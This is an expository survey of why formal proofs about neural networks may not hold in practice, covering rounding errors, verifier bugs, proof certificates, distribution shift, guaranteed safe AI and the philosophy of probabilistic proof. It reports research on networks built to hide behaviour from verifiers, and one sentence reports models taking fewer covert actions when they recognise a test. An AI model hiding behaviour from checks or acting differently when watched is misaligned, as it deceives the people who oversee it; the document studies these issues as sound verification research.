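A compressed model is a different network from the original, as whoever compressed it knows, so a proof about the original may not hold for it. A proof can also fail to hold for the network in use when every weight stays the same. Most proofs assume numbers have unlimited digits, whereas computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after each step. The inputs in practice can also differ from the ones the proof assumed.

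### What rounding does to a proved probability

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so 100 + 0.4 − 100 gives 0. If it subtracts first, 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4. Real machines usually keep about 7 or 16 digits, but a network adds thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software and even how many inputs are processed together.

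Let $\hat f(x)$ be the output that the machine calculates, and suppose it is always within $\delta$ of the exact output $f(x)$. For any threshold $c$,

$$P(f(x)\ge c+\delta)\;\le\;P(\hat f(x)\ge c)\;\le\;P(f(x)\ge c-\delta).$$

The first inequality holds because rounding can't push an exact output of at least $c+\delta$ below $c$. The second holds because a calculated output of at least $c$ must come from an exact output of at least $c-\delta$. An engineer who knows $\delta$ can therefore verify the exact network at the thresholds $c+\delta$ and $c-\delta$ and get limits that are certain to hold for the network as it runs.

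In the toy network from earlier, the exact probability of an output of at least 0.3 is 0.2. With rounding errors of up to one millionth, the probability on the machine is within one millionth of that. Rounding can matter much more for the property "the output is at least 0". Its exact probability is 1, but half of all inputs give exactly 0, so if rounding made those outputs even slightly negative, the probability would fall to one half.

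### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors could make a verifier's answers wrong. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to prove that no small change to an image would alter a network's classification of it. They chose images for which the proof only just succeeded, then found small changes that did alter the classification when the network ran on a real machine. They repeated this with several standard ways of computing the same layers, because each had its own rounding errors. By also choosing the network's weights, they made CROWN give wrong results too.

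Some verifiers already allowed for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can give on the machines that run it.

To test for practical soundness, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behavior depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. On a graphics card, one of them switched between these two accuracies when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. The researchers then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images per network.

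| What the network's hidden behavior depends on | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

Every configuration missed at least two of the four networks. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder case to luck, since nothing in those verifiers' design ensures them. The hardest network's hidden behavior never appeared in the eight environments they tried, so missing it had no effect there, but a proof meant to hold on any machine would have to cover it.

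They also prove that interval arithmetic covers the machine's output if it adds the numbers in the same order as the machine. If the order is unknown or varies, the computed interval can miss some outputs. Trying every order is impractical, because 20 numbers can be arranged in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

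### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues designed their networks to mislead verifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding misleads a verifier by accident. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both deliberate and accidental cases. The program tested certifies that changing an image by up to a given distance won't change the network's answer. It used exact fractions and had been formally proved correct, but the proof assumed that the network also used exact fractions.

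On three normally trained classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's search refuted none of the certificates for test images at the usual distances. It did find false certificates for specially chosen images, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, which lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered classifiers, the search refuted 24 certificates for the first (0.25% of those issued), 204 for the second (2.5%) and 370 for the third (7.9%). The search was incomplete, so there may be more false certificates. Rounding is probably a minor worry for engineers who trained the network themselves, but a serious one for those who received the weights from someone they don't trust.

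Murray also shows how to allow for rounding in the proof. When a unit adds up $n$ products, the rounding error is at most a fraction

$$\gamma_n=(1+u)^n-1$$

of the total size of the products, ignoring their signs, plus a minute allowance for numbers very close to zero. Here $u$ is the largest relative error of a single step, $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 784 inputs, $\gamma_n$ is about 0.005%. The formula holds for every order of additions.

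Each layer can magnify the error it receives by a limited factor and then adds its own, so the total error after layer $\ell$ is at most

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell .$$

The program calculates $\alpha_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ from the weights and a limit on the size of the numbers entering the layer. It certifies an image only if the top answer's lead exceeds the most that the lead could shrink in exact arithmetic plus two allowances for rounding, one for the original image and one for the altered image. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

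The table shows the share of test images that each version of the method could certify in 32-bit arithmetic. The version in the last column tightens the error limits using measurements from a more precise run of the same network.

| Images | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for the worst rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
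| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Color photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

This answers the objection about the order of additions, at least for fully connected ReLU networks on hardware that follows the standard rounding rules. The method still requires knowing the precision, and it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which many language models use. For a unit with 3,072 inputs, the worst-case error at that precision is about 3.5 times the total size of the products.

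Murray's method certifies single images, but the same kind of limit could supply the $\delta$ in the inequality above. Probabilistic verifiers also round when they add up the probabilities of the boxes they have settled. This is part of the rounding that Boetius and colleagues ignore. In 64-bit arithmetic, a million additions can shift a total close to 1 by at most about $10^{-10}$. This hardly affects their limits of 1.12% and 1.75% for the aircraft network, but it could invalidate a proof that a failure probability is below $10^{-12}$. A verifier could avoid the problem by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, both when it calculates each box's probability and when it adds the probabilities together.

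### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A verifier based on a sound method can still produce false proofs if its code has a bug. Developers usually look for bugs by comparing the results of different verifiers, which doesn't help when only one verifier produces a proof and nobody can find a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples that standard searches don't find. Each counterexample shows that a property is false, so any verifier that reports the property as proved must have a bug. Three well-known verifiers failed this test. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 of 30 false properties of three networks as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake on networks that average over small patches of an image. Both relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which was written as if the patches never overlapped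 or left gaps. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Boetius and colleagues built their program on the same library, but the networks they tested have no averaging layers, so they couldn't trigger this bug.

The field's annual competition included the benchmark in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) says that a claim to have proved any of the benchmark's properties probably indicates a bug. Errors were still common in 2026, when eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The count doesn't separate the two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer and 3,164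 that counted as correct, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a program gains on average from giving an uncertain answer if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The penalty discourages careless claims, but a program can score highly without being certain of its answers.

Rounding also complicates the judging. In earlier years, a counterexample could count even if it missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one program could receive credit for proving a property and another for disproving it. In 2026, the organizers ran every proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment, and only an exact violation could refute another program's proof. A counterexample whose output was within 0.0001 of a violation still earned full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could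 come out differently in another environment.

### Certificates that a simpler program can check

A verifier can write down evidence for its answer, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Suppose a failure would require $x+y\le1$, $x\ge0.7$ and $y\ge0.5$ all to hold. Adding the last two gives $x+y\ge1.2$, which contradicts the first, so no failure is possible. For a larger set of linear conditions, the certificate lists what to multiply each one by before adding them. Finding these numbers may take a long search, but the checking program only has to multiply and add.

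*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates made of fractions. A checker can process them without rounding, and nobody has to trust the program that found them. With $d$ variables, a contradiction never needs more than $d+1$ of the conditions, which helps keep the certificates short.

But the checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker also rounds its calculations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement with a machine-checked proof that its core is correct. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, which makes checking slower. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proof certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

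*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates. For branch and bound, a certificate could list the settled boxes, a proof for each one and an exact sum of their probabilities. This would be easy for the toy network, which needs only 29 pieces, but the list could become enormous for a network with more inputs.

### Matching the proof to the machine

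A certificate can prove a theorem about the exact network, but the machine may still calculate something else. One way to avoid this mismatch is to run the network on whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. As long as no result is too large to store, adding such numbers gives the same answer in any order. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. The proof must then cover the converted version, because converting the weights makes a different network.

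Another option is to specify the environment completely, including the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition. The verifier can then follow the same steps. This excludes many of the shortcuts that make graphics cards fast, and a software update may require a new proof.

A third approach verifies the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a benchmark for this. Murray reports that the benchmark's largest networks have 170,000 parameters and that current program verifiers settle few of its questions. Language models have billions of parameters, so full verification of their code is still far away.

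### When the real inputs follow another distribution

A perfect implementation doesn't help if the proof assumes the wrong inputs. Let $D$ be the assumed input distribution, $R$ the real one, and $A$ the set of inputs that make the network fail. The proved failure probability is $D(A)$ and the real one is $R(A)$. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, then

$$|R(A)-D(A)|\le d,$$

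because no event's probability differs by more than $d$. The same holds for every other property of the output, whatever the network.

If the proved probability is one in a million but $d$ may be as large as 1%, the real probability could be 1.0001%, about 10,000 times higher. The rule can't be improved without more information about the network, because a network could fail on exactly the inputs where the two distributions differ most.

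A small group of unusual users can have this effect. If one request in a thousand comes from people whose requests always cause a failure, the real failure rate is slightly above one in a thousand, however small the rate is for everyone else.

A stronger guarantee is possible if no input is much more likely in reality than the proof assumed. Suppose that $R(x)\le K\,D(x)$ for every input $x$. Adding up over the failing inputs gives

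$$R(A)=\sum_{x\in A}R(x)\;\le\;K\sum_{x\in A}D(x)=K\,D(A).$$

The same argument works for continuous inputs, with densities and integrals. If $K$ is 10, a proved probability of one in a million can rise to at most ten in a million. A limit on this ratio restricts how many times more likely a rare event can become, which a limit on total variation can't do.

It is also much harder to establish. The ratio has no limit if a real input has probability zero under the assumed distribution. Small differences between the two distributions can multiply over a long prompt. If the real probability of each token, given the tokens before it, can be 1.1 times the assumed one, the ratio for a prompt of 100 tokens can reach about 13,800.

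An engineer may be able to defend a limit on the ratio for most inputs but not all. If the exceptions have a total real probability of at most $\eta$, then

$$R(A)\le K\,D(A)+\eta .$$

With $K=10$, $\eta=0.1\%$ and a proved probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.101%. The exceptions account for almost all of it.

### Distributions fitted to data

Engineers often fit the input distribution to records. The census benchmark of Boetius and colleagues has about 38,000 possible combinations of four facts about a person. By the simple formula for estimating a whole distribution, an engineer would need about 130 million independent records to be 95% confident that the fitted distribution is within 0.01 of the true one in total variation distance. Fitting a Bayesian network can require far fewer records if its assumptions about which facts depend on each other are right, but the data may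 not be enough to confirm those assumptions.

Fitting a distribution to data also means that the result again holds only with some level of confidence. If the network's failure probability is certainly at most 2% under the fitted distribution, and we have 95% confidence that this distribution is within 0.01 of the real one, then we have 95% confidence that the real failure probability is at most 3%. The engineer could instead run the network on about 18,000 of the same records and estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, without fitting a distribution. For a single failure rate that isn't very small, direct testing is usually the better use of real data.

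When the input distribution changes, the regions that branch and bound has settled stay settled, and only their probabilities have to be recalculated. In the toy network, dividing the inputs into sixteenths gave limits of 0.125 and 0.25 for uniform inputs. If larger inputs are more likely, with density $2x$, the same regions give limits of 0.1875 and 0.375, and the exact probability is 0.3. The limits become loose if the new distribution puts much of its probability on regions that were left undecided.

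### Users who change, and users who attack

A network's outputs can change its later inputs. Advice from a collision-avoidance system alters the aircraft's course, which changes the next encounter. People share prompts that get useful answers from a chatbot. Even a perfect estimate of the past input distribution may therefore describe future inputs poorly.

An attacker can choose one failing input and send it every time, which makes the failure rate 100%. The likelihood-ratio rule still applies, but if that input had an assumed probability of one in a million, $K$ would have to be at least a million. Useful protection against an attacker who can choose any allowed input requires either a proof that covers every allowed input or a defense that adds its own randomness, such as randomized smoothing.

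Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that awareness of being evaluated made OpenAI models less likely to take covert actions.

### Proofs for many distributions at once

When the input distribution is uncertain, an engineer can look for limits on the failure probability that hold for every distribution in a set. Useful sets lie between two extremes. If the set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary probabilistic verification. If it contains every distribution on a region, the highest possible failure probability is 1 if any input in the region fails and 0 otherwise, so the problem becomes the classic one of checking whether any input fails.

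Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, develop a way to calculate such limits. An interval belief structure divides the values of an input into ranges and gives each range a lowest and a highest probability. Take a network that simply doubles its one input, and suppose we know only the following:

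| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60% to 70% | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 20% to 30% | 2 to 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 5% to 15% | 4 to 6 |

For every distribution that fits the table, the probability of an output of at most 3 lies between 60% and 95%. The output is always at most 3 in the first row, may be in the second, and never is in the third. The probability is lowest when the first row has 60% and none of the second row counts, and highest when the third row has only 5% and all of the second row counts.

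With several inputs, the result also depends on how they are related. Assuming independence can be misleading, as the earlier example with three rare conditions showed. A copula is a function that combines the distributions of separate variables into a joint distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use an imprecise copula, which sets upper and lower limits on this function, so the engineer doesn't have to assume independence or any other exact relationship.

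The method carries these limits through the network layer by layer. At each weighted sum, it adds every combination of ranges and calculates the least and greatest probability each combination can have. It also tracks how the sums depend on each other, since they share inputs. For a ReLU, it merges all the ranges that might contain values the ReLU changes to 0. The final limits hold for every input distribution that fits the description.

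The computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs or units. Five inputs with ten ranges each have 100,000 combinations, and a layer of 50 units with ten ranges each has $10^{50}$. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues haven't implemented the method yet and expect to need ways of merging ranges as they go. They have proved that such limits can be calculated soundly, but nobody will know how tight the limits are for a realistic network until someone tests the method. The limits also fail if the real distribution lies outside the set.

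### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees from networks to the effects of AI systems on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program.

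In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that such proofs are about symbols and can at best give approximate, short-term guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical system to check that it still matched the proof.

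The total variation rule makes this objection precise. If the world model's probabilities for harmful events can be wrong by one percentage point, a proved limit of one in a million on the probability of harm doesn't mean much, and improving the verifier can't change that.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that the approach offers guarantees based on explicit assumptions, which other people can examine and challenge, rather than certainty about the world. A world model doesn't have to predict everything, because it can allow for more possibilities than will occur, as a set of distributions does. A proof that covers all of these possibilities remains valid if the real world is among them.

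This answer works well for systems whose surroundings people can describe with generous limits. For example, a proof about a controller can allow for any sensor reading within the physical range and any wind up to a stated speed. The answer is less convincing for a chatbot that talks to millions of people. A model broad enough to include everything they might do with the chatbot's responses would probably include some harm from almost any useful response, so no useful system would pass.

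AI already helps considerably with the proving and programming in formal verification, although Dickson also doubted that it would make verification much easier before it was too late to matter. Vibecheck, a verifier built by "vibe coding", which means having an AI system write the code, came second in the 2026 verification competition. It scored 2,278.6 points, against the winner's 2,344.0, and none of its answers were listed as errors. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory of rounding errors and its machine-checked proofs.

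Murray still had to check that the definitions, axioms and main theorems expressed the intended mathematics, because a proof checker can't. The certifier that produced the experimental results is a separate Python program that has not been formally proved correct. For a network that classifies images, one person can review the definitions and test the program against known results. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would need the same kind of review, and much of what it describes would be human behavior, for which nobody has a reliable mathematical model.

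## Can a proof or a probabilistic argument make us certain?

People disagree about guaranteed safe AI partly because they expect different things from a guarantee. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about what a guarantee should provide since the 1970s, first over proofs that programs are correct and later over mathematical arguments that rely on random choices.

### Three meanings of "certain"

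A statement can be certain in the sense that it follows from its premises. If the toy network's input is uniform between 0 and 1, it follows that the output is at least 0.3 with probability 0.2. This relation between statements holds whether or not anyone has noticed it.

A person can be certain of a claim, meaning entitled to believe it without any doubt. The axioms of arithmetic have always implied that $2^{6972593}-1$ is prime, but nobody was entitled to believe it until someone had tested the number.

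An event can be certain in the sense that it has probability one. For example, the toy network's input differs from 0.65 with probability one, although 0.65 is a possible input.

Standard probability theory does not clearly separate the first two meanings when it is used to describe beliefs. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, points out that the theory requires a rational person to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the premises that imply it. Anyone sure of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be sure which 300-digit numbers are prime. Easwaran mentions two weaker versions of the theory that allow some doubt about mathematics, but considers neither complete.

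### Proofs that nobody reads

The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a logic for reasoning about programs in 1969. He hoped that once people had proved a program, its compiler and its hardware correct, they could predict the program's results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that this view is mistaken about how proofs persuade people. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss the proof, referees examine it, readers put it in their own words, and other people use the result. Even then, errors can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. American and Japanese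 topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's.

Program proofs get none of this attention because they are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so people must take it on faith. Even if it is correct, the programmer doesn't know how safe or dependable the program is, or what happens outside the conditions the proof assumes. A formal proof also can't show that the formal specification captures the informal need behind it.

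Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in the same journal. According to a later note on Lamport's *Letter to the Editor*, the paper made some excellent observations but left readers to choose between engineering without any verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters.

De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for a real program. Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) describes the operating-system kernel seL4 as verified in all its functions.

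Nobody will read the thousands of boxes in a branch-and-bound proof, but people can read the short argument that the method is sound and examine the program that checks the boxes. This partly answers the worry about unread proofs. If many people run the program on many networks, they have more chances to find its errors. They are then scrutinizing the tools that produce and check proofs instead of each proof. They can still miss errors, as happened when an error in a shared library led two well-known neural-network verifiers to report false properties as proved.

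### Can a proof describe a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can show what it will do. Fetzer concluded that no guarantee of a program's performance can be completely reliable, even in theory.

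In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and objected that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had in effect promised one. In Fetzer's terms, only absolute verification is conclusive, and physical systems allow only relative verification.

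Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traced much of the quarrel to a confusion between a mathematical model and the thing it describes. A theorem about a model of a computer also holds for the real computer if the model fits closely enough, though usually nobody can prove mathematically that it does. But the same is true whenever engineers apply mathematics, and Barwise saw no reason to trust program proofs less than other theorems about well-tested models. Computers are among the easier things to model, because people designed them and know how they work.

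The people who use a computer are much harder to model. Barwise notes that a good model of a user might have to include the user's goals, beliefs about the program, and even skill with a mouse. Many failures that people call bugs come from situations the designers didn't foresee, and a proof that the program carries out its algorithm can't prevent those failures.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, a verified kernel, still test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the verified interface is the one they intended. But testing can miss failures that happen only under rare conditions. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

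Fetzer was right that a proof doesn't make a machine's behavior certain. The proved limits on the failure rate of the aircraft network N4,3, for example, depend on assumptions that a physical computer may not satisfy. Such a proof can still be useful, because if the machine's failure rate falls outside the limits, either an assumption is wrong or the verifier has a bug, and engineers can investigate which.

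### Rabin's primality test

Another dispute concerns arguments that could mislead even if everyone calculated perfectly. The standard example is a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. In its modern form, the test works as follows for an odd number $n$:

1. Halve $n-1$ until the result is an odd number $d$.
2. Pick a random whole number $b$ from 1 to $n-1$.
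3. Find the remainders when $n$ divides $b^d, b^{2d}, b^{4d}$ and so on, up to $b^{(n-1)/2}$.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is $n-1$, then $b$ passes. Otherwise $b$ is a witness that $n$ is composite, meaning not prime.

If $n$ is prime, every $b$ passes, so a single witness proves that $n$ is composite. For $n=25$, the exponents to check are 3, 6 and 12. Choosing $b=2$ gives remainders of 8, 14 and 21, so 2 is a witness. Choosing $b=7$ gives 18 and then 24, so 7 passes even though 25 is composite. Of the 24 possible choices of $b$, 20 are witnesses, and only 1, 7, 18 and 24 pass.

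Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the choices are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $1/4^k$, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 rounds.

As with confidence levels, this isn't the probability that a number which passed is composite. That also depends on how common primes are. Only about one odd 300-digit number in 345 is prime, so the odds against a random one are 344 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, after 20 passes the odds that the number is composite are at most

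$$344\times\frac{1}{4^{20}} \approx 3\times10^{-10},$$

or about one in three billion.

Mathematicians rely on long proofs that are more likely to contain a mistake than Rabin's test is to give a wrong answer, yet they don't accept the test as a proof. In a 1997 article, Don Fallis asked what epistemic reason (one to do with knowing the truth) they could have for this. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that there is none, and that results confirmed by such tests should be publishable in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. In *Probabilistic proofs*, Fallis accepted that a high degree of certainty isn't enough to show that mathematicians have no such reason, and that one must also show that ordinary proofs have no other epistemic benefit.

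Easwaran summarizes several advantages that Fallis considered for proofs over probabilistic arguments. One is greater certainty, which proofs don't always provide. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, is about 10,000 pages long and almost certainly includes some invalid steps. Mathematicians accept it, even though Rabin's probabilistic test for prime numbers can easily have a smaller chance of error.

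Another possible difference between a proof and a probabilistic argument is conditional certainty. If nobody made a mistake, the conclusion of a proof must be true, whereas a faultless run of Rabin's test can still give a wrong answer by chance. Fallis replied that published proofs often leave gaps. Kurt Gödel published the second incompleteness theorem with only a sketch of its proof, and the full proof didn't appear for decades. Easwaran adds that conditional certainty is hard to define for proofs with gaps. If a "mistake" means drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow, then someone who jumps straight from the axioms to a theorem has made no mistake but hasn't proved the theorem.

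This reply has less force against the proofs that neural-network verifiers can produce, because a complete certificate leaves no gaps for a reader to fill. If the premises are true and every step follows the stated rules, the bound must be correct, whereas a bound from random samples can be false even then. Fallis may be right about journal articles, but exact verification still gives a conditional certainty that sampling does not.

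### Does the reader have to trust the author?

Easwaran accepts Fallis's objections for the sake of argument and proposes another difference between proofs and probabilistic arguments. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Ordinary proofs are transferable, even when they leave small gaps that experts can fill, but reports of random tests are not.

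Suppose an author claims that 25 is prime because the randomly chosen numbers 7, 18 and 24 all passed a primality test. A reader can repeat the calculations and confirm that all three pass. But the argument depends on the numbers being chosen at random, and the reader can't tell from the list whether the author picked them because they pass. An author can often find a hundred passing numbers for a large composite number too.

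A fixed public list of choices, such as successive digits of π, wouldn't solve the problem, because an author who needs only one prime from a large set can search the set for a composite number that passes the test using that list.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test themselves with their own random numbers. They don't need to verify the original author's random choices, which are part of the argument's history, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma another way. Readers of ordinary proofs also supply some steps themselves. If a proof uses the fact that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals.

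Easwaran had already considered readers who repeat the test, and calls such a result reproducible, like that of a scientific experiment. The new run has different steps, so the reader gathers new evidence instead of checking the author's argument. Easwaran and Jackson agree about what a reader can do, but disagree about whether repeating the test counts as transferring the same argument. Easwaran also leaves open whether mathematicians are right to demand transferability or should give it up in return for more results.

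The same issue arises when a company publishes a sampling certificate for a network. Suppose the company reports testing 3,000 random inputs without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A reader who has the network can confirm that it handles all 3,000 inputs correctly, but can't tell from the list whether the company left out inputs that failed. Publishing the seed, the starting number from which a program generates the inputs, only partly helps. A network that fails on 0.2% of inputs has a 0.25% chance of passing this test, so a company that secretly tries 1,000 seeds has over a 90% chance of finding one that gives a clean result.

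The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the network and state the property, then take the seed from a public source of randomness. This would prevent it from choosing a favorable seed or adjusting the network to suit the seed. Readers would still need evidence that the steps happened in this order, so the certificate wouldn't be transferable in Easwaran's strict sense, but they would have to trust the company much less.

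Easwaran's argument matters most when readers have no access to the network or lack the resources to repeat the test. Readers with access can still draw their own samples. The argument also doesn't weaken the certificate as evidence for the engineer who ran the test honestly.

A result that uses randomness doesn't always depend on trust. If a random test finds a failing input, any reader who can run the network can check the failure. A reader can also recalculate the probabilities of the responses found by the sampling verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues compared with BEAVER, and the resulting limits hold even if the author picked the responses by hand.

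### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even an honest author with a transferable proof can make a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) examines what this means for very small risks. One of its cases is the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, couldn't destroy the Earth.

Let $X$ be the harmful event and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

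$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A safety argument gives only the first factor, $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose a proof puts the probability of harm at one in a billion, the proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times0.999+10^{-2}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-5}.$$

Someone who accepts these figures should therefore put the risk at about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the proved figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the proof is wrong. The table shows how the total risk changes with each figure.

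| Proved risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Making the proved risk a thousand times smaller hardly changes the total. A second, independently written checker could reduce the chance of an undetected flaw, as in the third row. Testing can reduce the risk that remains if the proof is flawed, as in the fourth row. A long series of trials without a failure is evidence of a low failure rate whether or not the proof is sound, and about 6.9 million such trials give 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

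Rabin's test has a similar limit. Fifty rounds reduce the error probability to less than $10^{-30}$, but the computer may have malfunctioned or the program may contain a bug. Easwaran notes that we should also allow for an error in Rabin's theorem, though it is much simpler than the classification of finite simple groups. Beyond some point, more rounds should barely increase our confidence.

The calculation's main weakness is the source of its figures. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular proof is flawed, although a verifier's record on questions with known answers gives some idea. The risk if the proof is flawed should be the risk one would estimate without the proof, which is already tiny for some events. For example, a mistake in a proof that a coffee machine won't destroy the Earth doesn't raise the risk to 1%.

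### Does a very high probability amount to knowledge?

If you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the probability that you will lose is 99.9999%. Yet most philosophers who study knowledge say you don't know you will lose until you hear the result. If you did, you could also know that every other losing ticket will lose, and you would have little reason to keep yours.

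In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami defends mathematicians who reject Rabin's test as a source of knowledge, on the grounds that you can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. Suppose that either every ball in an urn is white or more than three quarters are black. You draw 20 balls, putting each one back, and all are white. If you now know that every ball is white, you also know that the next ball won't be black, which is like knowing that a lottery ticket will lose. In Rabin's test, the balls are the possible choices of $b$ and the black ones are witnesses.

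Easwaran had pointed out that a composite number would very probably have failed Rabin's test, whereas your evidence about a lottery ticket is the same whether it will win or lose. Hamami accepts that this makes the test better evidence, but not that it is enough for knowledge. If the 20 draws were unlucky and the next ball is black, you would still have expected a white one.

Hamami also borrows an idea from the philosopher Martin Smith. If your lottery ticket wins, you will be surprised, but nothing needs explaining, since any ticket could win. Likewise, if a number that passed Rabin's test turns out to be composite, bad luck is enough to explain it. The same distinction applies to verification. A 95% confidence limit from sampling can be false even if the engineer did everything right, but if a supposedly sound bound from exact verification is false, something must have gone wrong, and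 it makes sense to look for the error.

The argument depends on the view that nobody can know a lottery ticket will lose. That view is widespread, though Hamami names two philosophers who reject it. It also makes it awkward to say, as we ordinarily do, that people know things from memory or from a newspaper, because these sources are wrong far more often than once in a trillion times. Hamami's conclusion applies mainly to knowledge and leaves open whether a probabilistic proof can justify belief. An engineer deciding whether to use a network can weigh the probability of failure against the harm it would do, without settling whether anyone knows the network is safe.

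This lottery problem remains even with an exact proof. Suppose an engineer has proved that a network fails on exactly one input in a billion. The engineer may know the failure rate but, on the majority view, doesn't know that the network will handle the next random input correctly.

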